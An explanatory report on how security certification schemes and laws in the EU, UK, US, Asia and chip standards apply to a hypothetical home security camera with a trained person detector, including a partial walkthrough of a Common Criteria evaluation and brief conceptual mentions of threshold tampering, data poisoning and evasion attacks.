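# Security certification of connected devices and whether it treats AI components fairly

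## What a security certificate is and what equal competition would require

A security certificate is a formal statement by an organisation independent of a product's maker that the product meets a written set of security requirements. Certification took its modern form in the early 1980s, when the US government published criteria known as the Orange Book and had its own experts examine the computer systems it planned to rely on. It has since spread to databases, firewalls, operating systems and smart cards, and the European Union is now writing security rules for household devices that connect to the internet.

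Many of those devices contain a trained machine-learning model. For anyone who buys, builds or regulates them, this raises the questions of how much assurance a certificate gives when part of the product is a model, and whether model suppliers compete on the same terms as other suppliers.

The field takes its vocabulary from *Conformity assessment* (2020), by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. It defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", so a product can meet every requirement and still have a vulnerability that none of them covers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), usually called the Cybersecurity Act, states in its definition of an assurance level that the level "as such does not measure the security" of the product. A higher level means that the product was evaluated more thoroughly.

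### Who does what

Standard-setters write the requirements and often the method for checking them. ISO and IEC publish the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Standard-setters are also working on a newer set to support the EU's product-security law, the Cyber Resilience Act. The first of these came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

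Certifying a product against a standard requires a scheme, a set of rules that define which products qualify, which standard applies, who may check the products and what happens when a certified product turns out to be faulty. A scheme's owner can be a government, a trade association or a certification body. The main European example is EUCC, the EU scheme based on the Common Criteria. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains in *EUCC* that certification bodies have been able to issue certificates under the scheme since February 2025.

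The vendor starts the process by preparing the product and its documentation, choosing an evaluation laboratory and, usually, paying it. The laboratory studies the documentation, tests the product and sends its findings to a certification body, which reviews them and decides whether to issue the certificate. The people who worked with the vendor's engineers therefore don't make the final decision. *Necessary Static Code Analysis for Highest Level of Certification* (2024), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, also lists a sponsor, who commissions the evaluation and need not be the manufacturer. A camera maker could therefore sponsor the evaluation of a detection model that another firm built.

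National accreditation bodies assess the technical competence of laboratories and certification bodies, according to ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025). Under EUCC, accreditation is enough for work at the assurance level "substantial". At the level "high", the national cybersecurity certification authority must also authorise the laboratory and the certification body. TrustCB, a Dutch certification body, has accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council and authorisation from the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure.

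The buyer comes last and takes no part in certification. Earlier, under the Orange Book, the US government evaluated products it would itself depend on. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson traced the change to ITSEC, the European counterpart, which had the vendor pay for the evaluation. The Common Criteria kept that arrangement.

### Certificate, label, self-declaration and legal condition

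People use these words loosely, and vendors have some reason to let them blur.

| Form | Who vouches for the product | What a buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | A certification body independent of the vendor, after a laboratory's evaluation | A document with a stated scope and, in many schemes, an assurance level |
| Self-declaration | The vendor alone | The vendor's own claim, and a party to hold responsible for it |
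| Label | Whoever the label's rules name, which may be the vendor or an outside body | A mark: a simple pass, a grade or a description of features |
| Legal condition of sale | The law sets the requirements and fixes which proof counts | A product that shops may lawfully sell |

A certificate differs from a self-declaration because it comes from a body independent of the vendor. If a vendor pays a consultant to audit its camera on its behalf and under its control, ISO and IEC still class the result as first-party work. A label displays a result, so the same sticker could rest on laboratory tests in one scheme and on a form the vendor filled in under another. In *A Lemon by Any Other Label*, Garg sorted labels for connected devices into binary, graded and descriptive ones and found too little research to establish what makes a label effective.

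Certification under the Cybersecurity Act is voluntary unless another law requires it. A scheme may let vendors assess their own products, but only low-risk products at the lowest assurance level, "basic". Other laws can give a certificate more force through a presumption of conformity, which means that a certified product is presumed to comply with the law in question.

The largest such law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from 11 December 2027 to nearly everything with a data connection. Before a product goes on sale, its importer will have to confirm that the manufacturer has carried out the right assessment and affixed the CE marking, according to the summary in The Legal 500's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). For the category that holds most products, the law accepts the manufacturer's own assessment, as Mondaq's *Ireland Update* explains; firewalls and a few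 other listed types always need a third-party assessment, and smartcards may need a European certificate.

### The example: a home security camera

As a hypothetical example, a small company sells a camera that hangs over the front door, connects to the home Wi-Fi and sends an alert to the owner's phone when it detects a person. The company may have trained the person-detection model itself, licensed it from a specialist or used an open-source one.

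The camera's sensor captures an image. Input processing shrinks it, corrects the brightness and converts it into the grid of numbers that the model uses. The model file holds the layout of the calculation and the parameters, which are the numbers set by training. Separate software loads that file and runs the calculation on the camera's chip. This produces a score for the presence of a person, say 0.83, and the phone buzzes only if the score is at or above the decision threshold of 0.6.

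Two more parts, the training data and the update channel, are outside this path. The training data are thousands of labelled pictures that don't ship with the camera but determine what the model treats as a person. The update channel lets the vendor replace the model, the software or the threshold over the internet after the sale.

Some of the ways to attack these parts are old. An intruder could take over the device through a memory error in the software that runs the model, or through a forged update. Other attacks have no close equivalent in conventional code. A burglar who can raise the threshold from 0.6 to 0.99 can make the camera miss almost everything without changing a line of the program. Someone who slipped doctored pictures into the training data may have planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger, such as a pattern on a jacket. A burglar with no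 access to the device can try an evasion attack by carrying something that pushes the score under the threshold, and every file on the camera will still be genuine and every signature valid.

### Why buyers need a signal

A shopper comparing two such cameras sees a price, some sample footage and the phrase "AI person detection" on both boxes. Nothing in the shop shows that one camera accepts only model updates carrying the vendor's cryptographic signature, while the other loads any file it receives.

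*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of what happens next, using a model of used cars whose sellers know their quality and whose buyers don't. Suppose quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides. At a price *p* (up to 2), only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which a buyer values at 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*, less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the better cars leave the market as the price falls, and in the end nobody trades.

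People still buy cameras for other reasons, but firms stop competing on security. In *A Security Market for Lemons*, Schneier (2007) recalled that more than a hundred firewall products competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that the winners were easy to set up and didn't annoy their users. This is an expert's recollection rather than a measurement, but later work on connected devices also describes buyers who can't judge security. According to the Delft dissertation *The Signals We Send* (2025), consumers still lack the information to identify secure devices when they buy, and may rely on hints such as complaints in online reviews.

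A certificate that buyers trust would correct some of this and could also help competition. Akerlof counted brand names among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. A famous camera maker already has that signal, which a start-up lacks, so the certificate is most valuable to the start-up.

A security certificate works only if an insecure camera has trouble getting one. Anderson argued that a vendor who pays for its own evaluation has an incentive to look for the laboratory that will ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. The threat of losing their licence was supposed to deter laboratories from being lax. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases, and the Common Criteria approach had not proved satisfactory in any of them. Disputed cases will look worse than typical ones, so these show that such failures happen but not how often.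 Labels carry a similar risk. An article published by the computing association USENIX warned that, without sound institutions behind them, the labels themselves could become a lemons market.

Even an honest signal can harm competition. Akerlof noted that institutions of this kind are by nature not small and scattered, and that concentrations of power can develop around them. A laboratory charges the same fee whether a vendor sells five hundred cameras or five million. Once retailers or public purchasers require a certificate, it can shut out a start-up that it would otherwise have helped to reach buyers. Google, itself a large vendor, has warned that inconsistent national schemes may become a significant barrier to entry for smaller vendors.

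Signals such as certificates and labels also fail to address harm to strangers. Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024) report that observers blame insecure devices on externalities as well as poor information, since manufacturers escape the consequences once the devices are on the market. A hijacked camera that helps flood someone else's website does its owner almost no harm, so even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay extra to prevent it. For this kind of harm, the argument for making security a legal condition of sale is much stronger than the argument for a better label.

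### Four tests of a level playing field

"Level playing field" is too vague to check, but four narrower tests cover most of what a supplier could fairly ask of certification.

1. The same product gets the same verdict whichever laboratory or country handles it. If a French laboratory fails the camera because anyone on the home network can replace its model file, a Dutch one should fail it too.
2. One evaluation opens several markets. A vendor whose camera has passed in Europe should not have to buy the same tests again to sell it in Japan.
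3. Small firms and open-source developers can afford to enter. A ten-person camera company, or the volunteers behind an open-source person detector, should be able to get through with the money and staff they have.
4. Equal security claims face an equal burden of proof, whether a function uses machine learning or conventional code, and whoever supplies the model. If two vendors both claim that their camera will alert the owner to a visitor, a learned detector and a hand-written motion rule need evidence of equal strength, and so do a detector from a large cloud company and one from a start-up.

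Some evidence suggests that the first test is hard to pass but that the difficulty is avoidable. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with ten people who worked with the Common Criteria and eight who worked with DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Some of the Common Criteria group acknowledged differences between American and European practice, and saw the most trouble with complex products. The aviation group described far more consistency, which they attributed to yearly meetings between evaluators, shared position papers and continuous training. These are perceptions from a small sample, and the study did not compare two laboratories' results on the same product.

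The tests can also conflict. Meeting the second makes the first more important, because once one laboratory's verdict counts in every market, the most lenient laboratory sets the standard for all of them. A low-cost certificate can also limit a product to a smaller market. The French agency ANSSI runs a fixed-time, low-cost evaluation called CSPN, whose results count in France and, through an agreement with the German agency BSI, in Germany. Common Criteria certificates are recognized internationally, but ANSSI lists their cost as high.

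Making verdicts more consistent puts new technology in particular at a disadvantage. One remedy for diverging verdicts is the protection profile, a reusable set of requirements and specified test activities for a type of product. Ferreira and colleagues found that this kind of rigidity makes verdicts more reliable and argued that it can also hold back innovation. A vendor whose motion sensor fits an existing profile can follow that profile. If no profile covers a learned detector, its vendor must build its own case for certification and present it to evaluators who may never have seen such a detector.

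Who holds the evidence also matters. In the same interviews, an aviation developer said that suppliers often charged extra for evidence about their components, and that the vendor usually ended up paying for the supplier's certification. For the camera, whoever trained the model holds the training records. A large supplier can prepare that evidence once and sell it to many customers, while an open-source project may have nobody to prepare it.

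The fourth test can also fail in the AI component's favor. If the vendor has only the camera's network functions evaluated, it has to prove nothing about the AI detector, while a rival that includes its conventional motion sensor in the evaluation has to defend that sensor in full. Both cameras are still sold with a certificate.

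## Working out which certificates and labels a device needs

The certificates and labels a product needs depend on the country of sale and the category that country's law puts it in. For the home security camera, they depend mainly on its having Wi-Fi and on people buying it to guard their homes, and the trained detector changes almost nothing.

### The EU's radio rules, until December 2027

Any device with Wi-Fi counts as radio equipment in the EU. Since 1 August 2025, makers of connected radio equipment have had to meet up to three cybersecurity requirements under the Radio Equipment Directive. The device must not harm the network, it must protect personal data and, if it handles money, it must guard against fraud. A European Commission regulation repeals the measure behind these requirements from 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes over. The Commission noted in its reasons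 for the repeal that market authorities can still pursue equipment sold between the two dates.

Most manufacturers will want to use EN 18031, which has one part for each of the three requirements. It is a harmonised standard, meaning European standards bodies wrote it at the Commission's request and the Commission then listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows such a standard in full gets the presumption of conformity and can assess its own product. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated.

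The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* notes that the listing came with restrictions. According to a summary by CAICT, a Chinese research institute, one concerns users who set no password, another parental control over toys and childcare devices, and another the security of updates. The password restriction is the one a camera maker is likely to run into. If the setup screen lets the owner skip the password, the maker loses the presumption of conformity on that point and has to go to a notified body.

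EN 18031-3, the part on fraud, accepts digital signatures, secure communication, access control or another method as protection for updates. The European Commission (2025) decided that none of these methods is enough alone where a device handles financial assets. This restriction doesn't apply to a camera that takes no payments, though a burglar would have just as much reason to compromise its updates.

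EN 18031-2, the part on personal data, applies to the footage itself. According to iTeh Standards' *EN 18031-2:2024* (2024), it includes mappings to the consumer-device standard EN 303 645 and the industrial standard IEC 62443-4-2, so a vendor can reuse some of its evidence elsewhere. The work should also carry over to the new Cyber Resilience Act, because the European Commission says the Act's requirements include all the elements of the radio requirements.

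### Where the camera falls under the Cyber Resilience Act

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, a product's category determines who must assess it. Makers can assess their own products in the default category. Above that are two classes of "important" products, followed by a short list of "critical" products such as smartcards. Class I includes password managers, routers, operating systems and smart home products with security functions. Class II, which always requires an outside assessment, includes firewalls and tamper-resistant chips.

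The camera belongs to class I. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (European Commission, 2025) describes the category as remotely controllable products that protect consumers' physical security in a residential setting, and it names home security cameras. Because of the residential condition, a vendor that sold the same hardware and detector only to shops, for their stockrooms, could argue that its camera belongs in the default category.

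A product's class depends on the core functionality of the whole product. Browsers are on the class I list, for example, but the European Commission says a news app doesn't fall into class I just because it has a built-in browser. Likewise, the camera stays in class I whatever operating system or detector it contains.

The rule also works the other way, in favour of the model's supplier. No category on the list describes a person detector, so a firm that sells one to camera makers as a separate software product would fall into the default category and could assess it itself. (The Act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". The program that runs the model clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a file of parameters alone does.) The camera maker can't simply rely on that assessment, because it must exercise due diligence over every component it builds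 in. If volunteers wrote the detector and earn nothing from it, they have no manufacturer's duties under the Act, and the work falls to the camera maker.

### Who tests the camera, and the standard that isn't ready

A class I manufacturer can assess its own product only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the Commission's "common specifications" or a European certification scheme at the "substantial" level or above. Otherwise it must choose between two procedures involving an outside assessor, called a notified body. In an EU-type examination, the notified body examines the design and a specimen, and the manufacturer then has to keep production in line with what the body approved. In full quality assurance, the notified body assesses and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system. A firm with many products may prefer full quality assurance, but a ten-person company with one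 camera probably won't.

So the camera maker's costs depend on whether a suitable standard exists in time. It needs EN 304 632, which covers smart home products with security functions and is listed in the *CYBER-EUSR Work Programme* (2025) of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Germany's national process for the standard began on 19 August 2026, according to *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home products with security functionalities*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute.

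Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme* (2026), a critical Czech article, describes the work that remains on the product standards. ETSI finished 17 final drafts on 13 August 2026, and national consultations on them were to end between mid-September and mid-November. ETSI must then deal with the comments, approve and publish each standard, and wait for the European Commission to list it. Only the listing creates the presumption of conformity. The generic standard of 18 November 2026 doesn't replace the product standards, since the Commission describes it as a common framework on which the detailed standards will build.

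The timetable for the standards has moved while the law's has not. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reports a draft amendment from July that would give the standards bodies two more months. These are the dates as they stand, from the law and from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* implementation page:

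| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on designating notified bodies begin to apply |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2026 | Member states should have enough notified bodies |
| 30 October 2027 | Further standards due |
| 11 December 2027 | All remaining duties apply |

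A vendor that waits for the October 2027 batch would have six weeks to apply a new standard before the law applies. Every other maker of a class I product without a standard would be looking for a notified body in the same weeks. Lupa.cz raises the possibility that the EU will have to postpone the Act, as it postponed its rules on high-risk AI. That is speculation, and a small vendor would be taking a large risk by relying on a postponement. It is safer to approach a notified body early in 2027, even if the standard arrives and makes the appointment unnecessary.

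### What the Act demands of the product and its updates

The requirements are general. The camera must ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must control access, protect stored and transmitted footage, process no more data than it needs, keep its essential functions available after an incident and record security-relevant activity. It must also protect "commands, programs and configuration" against manipulation the user hasn't authorised. This last requirement should cover the burglar who raises the detector's threshold, because the threshold is part of the configuration.

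The manufacturer assesses the risks in writing, uses that assessment to decide which requirements apply, and justifies any it leaves out. The European Union deliberately made the requirements "technology-neutral". For example, a vulnerability is any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so the term is not limited to faulty code. A printed pattern that hides a visitor from the detector might well qualify. But a vendor that never considers such a pattern in its risk assessment has no reason to test for it, and if the vendor assesses itself, there is nobody else to point out the omission.

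On updates the Act is much more specific than the other regimes in this section:

- Security updates are free and, where applicable, install automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out.
- Support lasts at least five years, unless people can expect to use the product for less time than that.
- The buyer can see the month and year in which support ends at the time of purchase.
- Each security update stays available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.
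- Where technically feasible, the vendor ships security fixes separately from new features.

A fix that repairs a memory error is easy to tell apart from a new feature. But a detector retrained to resist the printed pattern will probably also behave differently on ordinary visitors, which would make the update both a security fix and a change of function. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces guidance that gives 67 practical examples and covers what counts as a substantial modification, but the guidance isn't binding.

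Manufacturers must also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's software components that covers at least the top-level dependencies. The list doesn't have to include training data, because the duty concerns software.

The reporting duties already apply, including to cameras on the market before December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

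### The clause on machine learning

The Act does mention attacks on models in its introductory recitals. According to Recital 51, the risk assessment for products that are also high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act should take account of "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". Data poisoning means tampering with training data, and adversarial attacks include evasion.

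This probably doesn't help the buyer of the camera. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, which means recognising who somebody is from a distance, but a detector that reports only that someone is at the door doesn't identify anyone. If the vendor added face recognition, the answer could change, and so could the risks that the assessment should cover.

Delays to the AI Act's high-risk rules weaken the clause further. According to Lupa.cz, some of these rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and toys only from August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* (2026) records that a provision aligning the two laws on cybersecurity became applicable on 2 August 2026. Even so, the Act deems a high-risk product to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity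 requirement if it fulfils the general list above and its declaration of conformity shows the necessary level of protection. Whether a product qualifies therefore depends heavily on what the declaration must contain to show that protection.

The Commission's description of the product categories also mentions AI, but only as a feature. It includes "browsers with AI agent integration" among the browsers and sets no requirement for the agent.

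### The baseline standard and the UK's law

Much of the regulation of consumer devices outside the EU developed from EN 303 645. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* describes it as a set of high-level provisions and lists smart cameras among its examples. The standard is voluntary unless a law, a label or a buyer requires it.

The provisions use "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations, and ETSI expects later revisions to turn current recommendations into obligations. One obligation directly affects model updates. Any critical security parameters that a device uses to check its software updates must be unique to that device, according to the wording reproduced in the templates of StrictDoc, a documentation tool. An attacker who extracts such a secret from one camera then can't use it to forge updates for other cameras.

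Another provision of the standard requires the device's software to validate data that arrive through a user interface, a programming interface or a network. It does not cover the picture that a burglar presents to the camera's lens.

The UK made a small part of this baseline compulsory. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its 2023 regulations have placed three duties on manufacturers of consumer connectable products. Passwords must be unique to each device or set by the user. Manufacturers must publish a contact for reporting security problems and say when they will respond. They must also publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, with an end date.

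A vendor can meet that last duty with a very short period, because the regulations require a date but set no minimum. The EU's five-year minimum is much harder to meet for a company that expects to replace its camera line every two years. The vendor also assesses its own compliance, and the product must come with a statement of compliance. But penalties can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Northern Ireland also applies the EU's radio rules, so a vendor that sells throughout the UK can't rely on the shorter British list alone.

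### Labels in Singapore and Japan

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020, with four levels that each build on the one below. At level 1 the developer declares that the product meets basic requirements such as unique default passwords and software updates. Level 2 also requires evidence of secure development, including a threat assessment, but still relies on the developer's declaration. At level 3 an approved laboratory analyses the software, and at level 4 a laboratory also tries to break into the device.

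The scheme began as voluntary for most products, with Wi-Fi routers as the exception. The label lasts only while the developer supports the device with security updates, and for three years at most. Four marks on a camera box mean that a professional has attacked the camera, because the published description of level 4 calls for penetration testing. By custom, this covers attacks on interfaces, software and network traffic. A tester could also hold a patterned jacket in front of the lens to try to fool the camera's image recognition, but a vendor can earn level 4 without that test.

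Japan's JC-STAR scheme, run by the Information-technology Promotion Agency, opened in March 2025 and also has four levels, shown as stars. Vendors declare their own conformity for one or two stars, but three and four stars require an independent evaluation. The one-star criteria apply to all connected products and include the ability to update the device's software, while the two-star criteria are specific to a product type. One-star labels last two years. The planned higher levels for network cameras matter most to vendors that want public-sector customers, and a company selling to households could start with one star.

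### The United States and China

US federal law does not require a home camera to have a security certificate. The camera's radio needs approval under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, but that approval concerns interference. Since 2020, California law has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices. For devices that people access from outside the home, a password unique to each device, or one that the user must create before first use, can satisfy this requirement.

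In March 2024 the FCC adopted rules for the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary national label for wireless consumer devices. Accredited laboratories would test devices against criteria from the standards agency NIST, and a QR code would lead buyers to details such as the support period. In 2025 the FCC began investigating the lead administrator, UL Solutions, over its ties to China, and the company gave up the role in December 2025, before any product carried the mark. A presidential order had set 4 January 2027 as the date from which federal agencies should require the mark on consumer devices they buy. A household-camera start-up has little reason to plan a launch around the mark.

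China marks compulsory standards GB and recommended ones GB/T. Its Cybersecurity Law requires listed critical network equipment and specialised security products to pass certification or testing before sale. The lists cover products such as high-capacity routers and firewalls, but not ordinary home cameras. A home camera vendor still needs radio approval. The law also requires the vendor to fix and report vulnerabilities and to provide security maintenance for the period agreed with customers.

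The rules tighten if the same company sells to the police or a city government. The compulsory standard GB 35114 covers video networks for public security, and its grades run from authenticating the camera to signing the video and then encrypting it. These grades protect the footage on its way from the camera but don't cover the detector's result. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI, which commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening the monitoring of AI risks but sets no security requirement for products.

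### Schemes for chips, factories and cryptography

Other schemes cover only a part of the camera, or a version of it made for a different customer. A camera maker usually comes across them in its chip supplier's brochure.

SESIP is a method from the industry body GlobalPlatform that Europe has adopted as EN 17927. It applies ideas from the Common Criteria to the chips and software platforms that connected devices run on. It has five levels, starting with self-assessment, and its catalogue of functions includes secure platform updates. PSA Certified, which the chip designer Arm founded with several laboratories, concentrates on the chip's root of trust, the small protected area that holds keys and checks what the device loads. Level 1 uses a questionnaire that a laboratory reviews, level 2 uses a time-limited laboratory test against software attacks, and level 3 adds testing against substantial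 hardware attacks.

Both can help a camera maker. If the root of trust holds the key that verifies new model files, the chip's certification is evidence that an attacker will struggle to read or replace that key. But a badly trained or backdoored model will still pass verification if the vendor signed it.

IEC 62443 covers industrial control systems, so it would apply to the camera only in a version for factories. One part sets rules for the supplier's development process, and another, IEC 62443-4-2, sets technical requirements for components at four security levels. A component has to support updates, and from the second level up it has to check that an update is authentic.

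FIPS 140-3 is narrower still, covering only cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption. Under this US standard, accredited laboratories test modules at one of four levels before the American and Canadian governments validate them. Federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information. A vendor that wants to sell to these agencies could buy a validated encryption library for the camera's video stream, but the validation would cover only that library.

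### The schemes side by side

| Scheme or law | Must the home camera meet it? | Who checks | Software updates | Machine learning in the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU radio rules, with EN 18031 | Yes, until 10 December 2027 | Vendor if it follows the standard in full, otherwise a notified body | Secure update mechanism | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, from 11 December 2027 | As above | Free security fixes, normally for at least five years | Only for high-risk AI: "data poisoning or adversarial attacks" |
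| ETSI EN 303 645 | No, unless another scheme or a buyer points to it | Depends on that scheme | Secure updates, published support period | None |
| UK product security regime | Yes | Vendor | Published end date, no minimum period | None |
| Singapore's label | No | Vendor at levels 1 and 2, laboratory from level 3 | Support for as long as the label lasts | None |
| Japan's JC-STAR | No | Vendor for one or two stars, outside evaluator above that | Software must be updatable | None |
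| US Cyber Trust Mark | No | Accredited laboratory | Published support period | None |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | General duties yes, pre-sale testing no | Designated body, for listed products | Maintenance for the agreed period | A general article on AI, with no product requirement |
| SESIP | No (chips and platforms) | Laboratory above level 1 | Secure platform update | None |
| PSA Certified | No (chips) | Laboratory | Root of trust checks updates | None |
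| IEC 62443-4-2 | No (industrial components) | Certification body, if the buyer wants one | Authenticity check from the second level | None |
| FIPS 140-3 | No (cryptographic modules) | Accredited laboratory, then government | Authenticity check on loaded software | None |

"None" means that the scheme sets no requirement specific to a trained model. General requirements can still apply to the file that holds the model, as the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on configuration does.

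### The shortest route to sale in the EU, the UK and the US

Suppose the ten-person company wants to sell in these three places by summer 2027 and spend as little as the law allows.

For the EU, the manufacturer applies EN 18031-1 and EN 18031-2, makes the owner set a password, documents its own assessment and affixes the CE marking. It also needs the usual evidence on radio performance and electrical safety. For the UK, it publishes a contact address and an end date for updates, and prepares the statement of compliance. For the US, it obtains the FCC's radio approval and relies on the same password rule to meet California's requirements. This route does not require an independent tester to examine the camera's security.

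From 11 December 2027, the EU requirements change for cameras that the company newly places on the market. If EN 304 632 is ready and listed, the company can still assess itself. If not, a notified body must be involved. Cameras already in people's homes stay outside the Act's main requirements unless the company substantially modifies them. This exception matters because the cameras' AI model keeps changing.

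The company may now meet every requirement of the route and still know very little about its detector. An attempt to install a forged model on the camera gets some attention because of the EU's rules on secure updates, but an attempt to alter the detection threshold may get less. EN 18031 lists the kinds of asset to protect, such as network functions, security functions and personal data, and the threshold doesn't obviously fit any of them. A conscientious vendor would include it anyway, and the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to protect configuration makes it harder to leave out.

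The route requires nothing to address the backdoor. No one asks the company where its training pictures came from, whether an outsider could have added some, or whether the firm that licensed it the model kept any records. A valid signature on the model file shows that the file came from the vendor, but not what the model learned.

None of the three markets requires a test of the evasion attack either, such as having someone walk past the camera in a patterned jacket and counting the alerts. The route also doesn't include a check of how often the detector misses an ordinary visitor on a dark evening, though a buyer might reasonably assume that "AI person detection" on the box implies one. Two companies could follow the same steps and put the same CE marking on their cameras, even if one detector misses one visitor in a hundred and the other misses a third of them.

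## Taking a product through a Common Criteria evaluation

The shortest legal route to sale doesn't require an independent laboratory to attack the camera, so a vendor that wants such a test has to arrange it, for example through a Common Criteria evaluation. The vendor writes down what the camera protects and against whom, and the laboratory checks whether that claim holds. The laboratory doesn't look for every problem that might matter to the owner, so how useful the evaluation is depends heavily on what the vendor wrote.

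The examples below follow EUCC, whose rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*. EUCC doesn't allow vendors to assess their own products at any level.

### Drawing the boundary

The vendor begins by choosing the target of evaluation, which can be a whole product or part of one. The camera's vendor has at least three sensible options:

- the whole device, with its hardware, firmware, detector and update mechanism
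- the firmware that handles logins, video encryption and updates, without the detector
- the detector alone, meaning the model file and the software that runs it, which would suit a firm that sells detectors to camera makers

A certificate for the whole device gives the buyer the most information, but the vendor must then provide evidence for every part, including a detector it may have licensed from another firm. Under EUCC, the certification body must specify whether a certificate covers the entire product or only parts of it, but a shopper who sees a mark on the box probably won't check.

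A boundary can also be too wide. If it includes the vendor's servers, the vendor has to keep their software fixed throughout the evaluation. The vendor also has to promise that the cameras it sells under the certificate are "strictly identical" to the certified one, which is difficult if the vendor retrains the model every few months.

Two EUCC rules reduce the work. If the camera relies on an EUCC-certified chip, the vendor can apply for a composite evaluation, in which the laboratory that evaluated the chip shares its findings with the one evaluating the camera. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) also lets a certification body certify a product series, a family of products built on the same functional basis. A vendor with indoor and outdoor versions of its camera could ask for this, though the certification body decides case by case.

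### Stating the threats and assumptions

The vendor sets out its claims in a document called the security target. Under Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022), this normally starts with the threats, the security policies of the organisation that will use the product, and the assumptions about its surroundings. The vendor derives security objectives from these, and then detailed requirements from the objectives. The camera's security target might include:

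- a threat that someone on the home network installs a forged model file or raises the detection threshold
- a threat that someone who has bought or stolen a camera extracts its firmware, including the model
- an assumption that the owner's phone is free of malware

Each threat must lead to an objective for the camera or its surroundings. The evaluators check these links, but not whether the vendor chose the right threats. Vendors normally draw up their threats from a risk assessment, which *CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria manual for evaluators, treats as outside the standard's scope. As with self-assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, the patterned jacket is likely to be tested only if the vendor thought of it.

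Assumptions need even more care, because the laboratory takes them as given. Suppose the vendor assumes that no stranger can touch the camera, which would remove the firmware threat altogether. That assumption is reasonable for a camera in a locked server room but false for one beside a front door, and a buyer would have to read the security target to discover that the certificate depends on it.

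### Choosing a protection profile, or doing without one

If a protection profile already exists for the type of product, the vendor can claim conformance to it and skip much of this work. The *Common Criteria* page from Canada's Cyber Centre recommends that system architects match their needs to existing profiles, so conforming to one can also help a vendor win customers.

The camera has no obvious protection profile to use. EUCC's recommended profiles cover passports, signature devices, payment terminals, tachographs, SIM platforms and various security chips, but not cameras. The vendor would therefore have to write its own security target without one, which EUCC allows. Other vendors do this. The Swedish laboratory Combitech's *Current certifications* page lists an OpenText login product and two Kyocera printer models with no profile. The same two printer models also appear in a separate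 entry with a profile, presumably because some customers ask for one.

A poorly fitting profile can be worse than none, because profiles can demand exact conformance, which limits the evaluation to the profile's scope. If a vendor chose such a profile for general connected devices and it didn't mention machine learning, the vendor couldn't add its own requirement on the detector, however good its evidence. It would need a version of the profile, or an add-on module, that covered detectors.

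Writing everything from scratch leaves more room for mistakes. In the introduction to the newest edition of the standard, ISO/IEC (2026) warns that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties "can result in meaningless evaluation results". For instance, a vendor could write careful requirements for its camera's login screen and none for the update mechanism, and a laboratory could confirm that the camera meets every requirement.

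### Filling in the requirements

A security target contains two types of requirement. Functional requirements state what the product must do, such as authenticate users before they can do anything. Assurance requirements state what evidence the vendor must supply and what the evaluators must do with it.

Functional requirements come from a catalogue in Part 2 of the standard, which ISO/IEC (2026) recently reissued. Many are sentences with blanks to fill in. FMT_MTD.1, for example, restricts who can change the data that the security functions depend on. The camera's vendor could fill it in so that only the owner, after logging in, may change the detection threshold. The vendor must also define which roles exist, because FMT_MTD.1 depends on another requirement about roles. For the firmware threat, the vendor could use FPT_PHP.3, "resistance to physical attack".

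The protection a requirement gives can depend on how the vendor fills in its blanks. If the vendor wrote "any user on the local network" instead of "the owner", the camera could satisfy FMT_MTD.1 while leaving the threshold open to anyone with the Wi-Fi password. The evaluators should notice if this contradicts a stated threat, but they will have nothing to compare it with if the vendor left the threat out.

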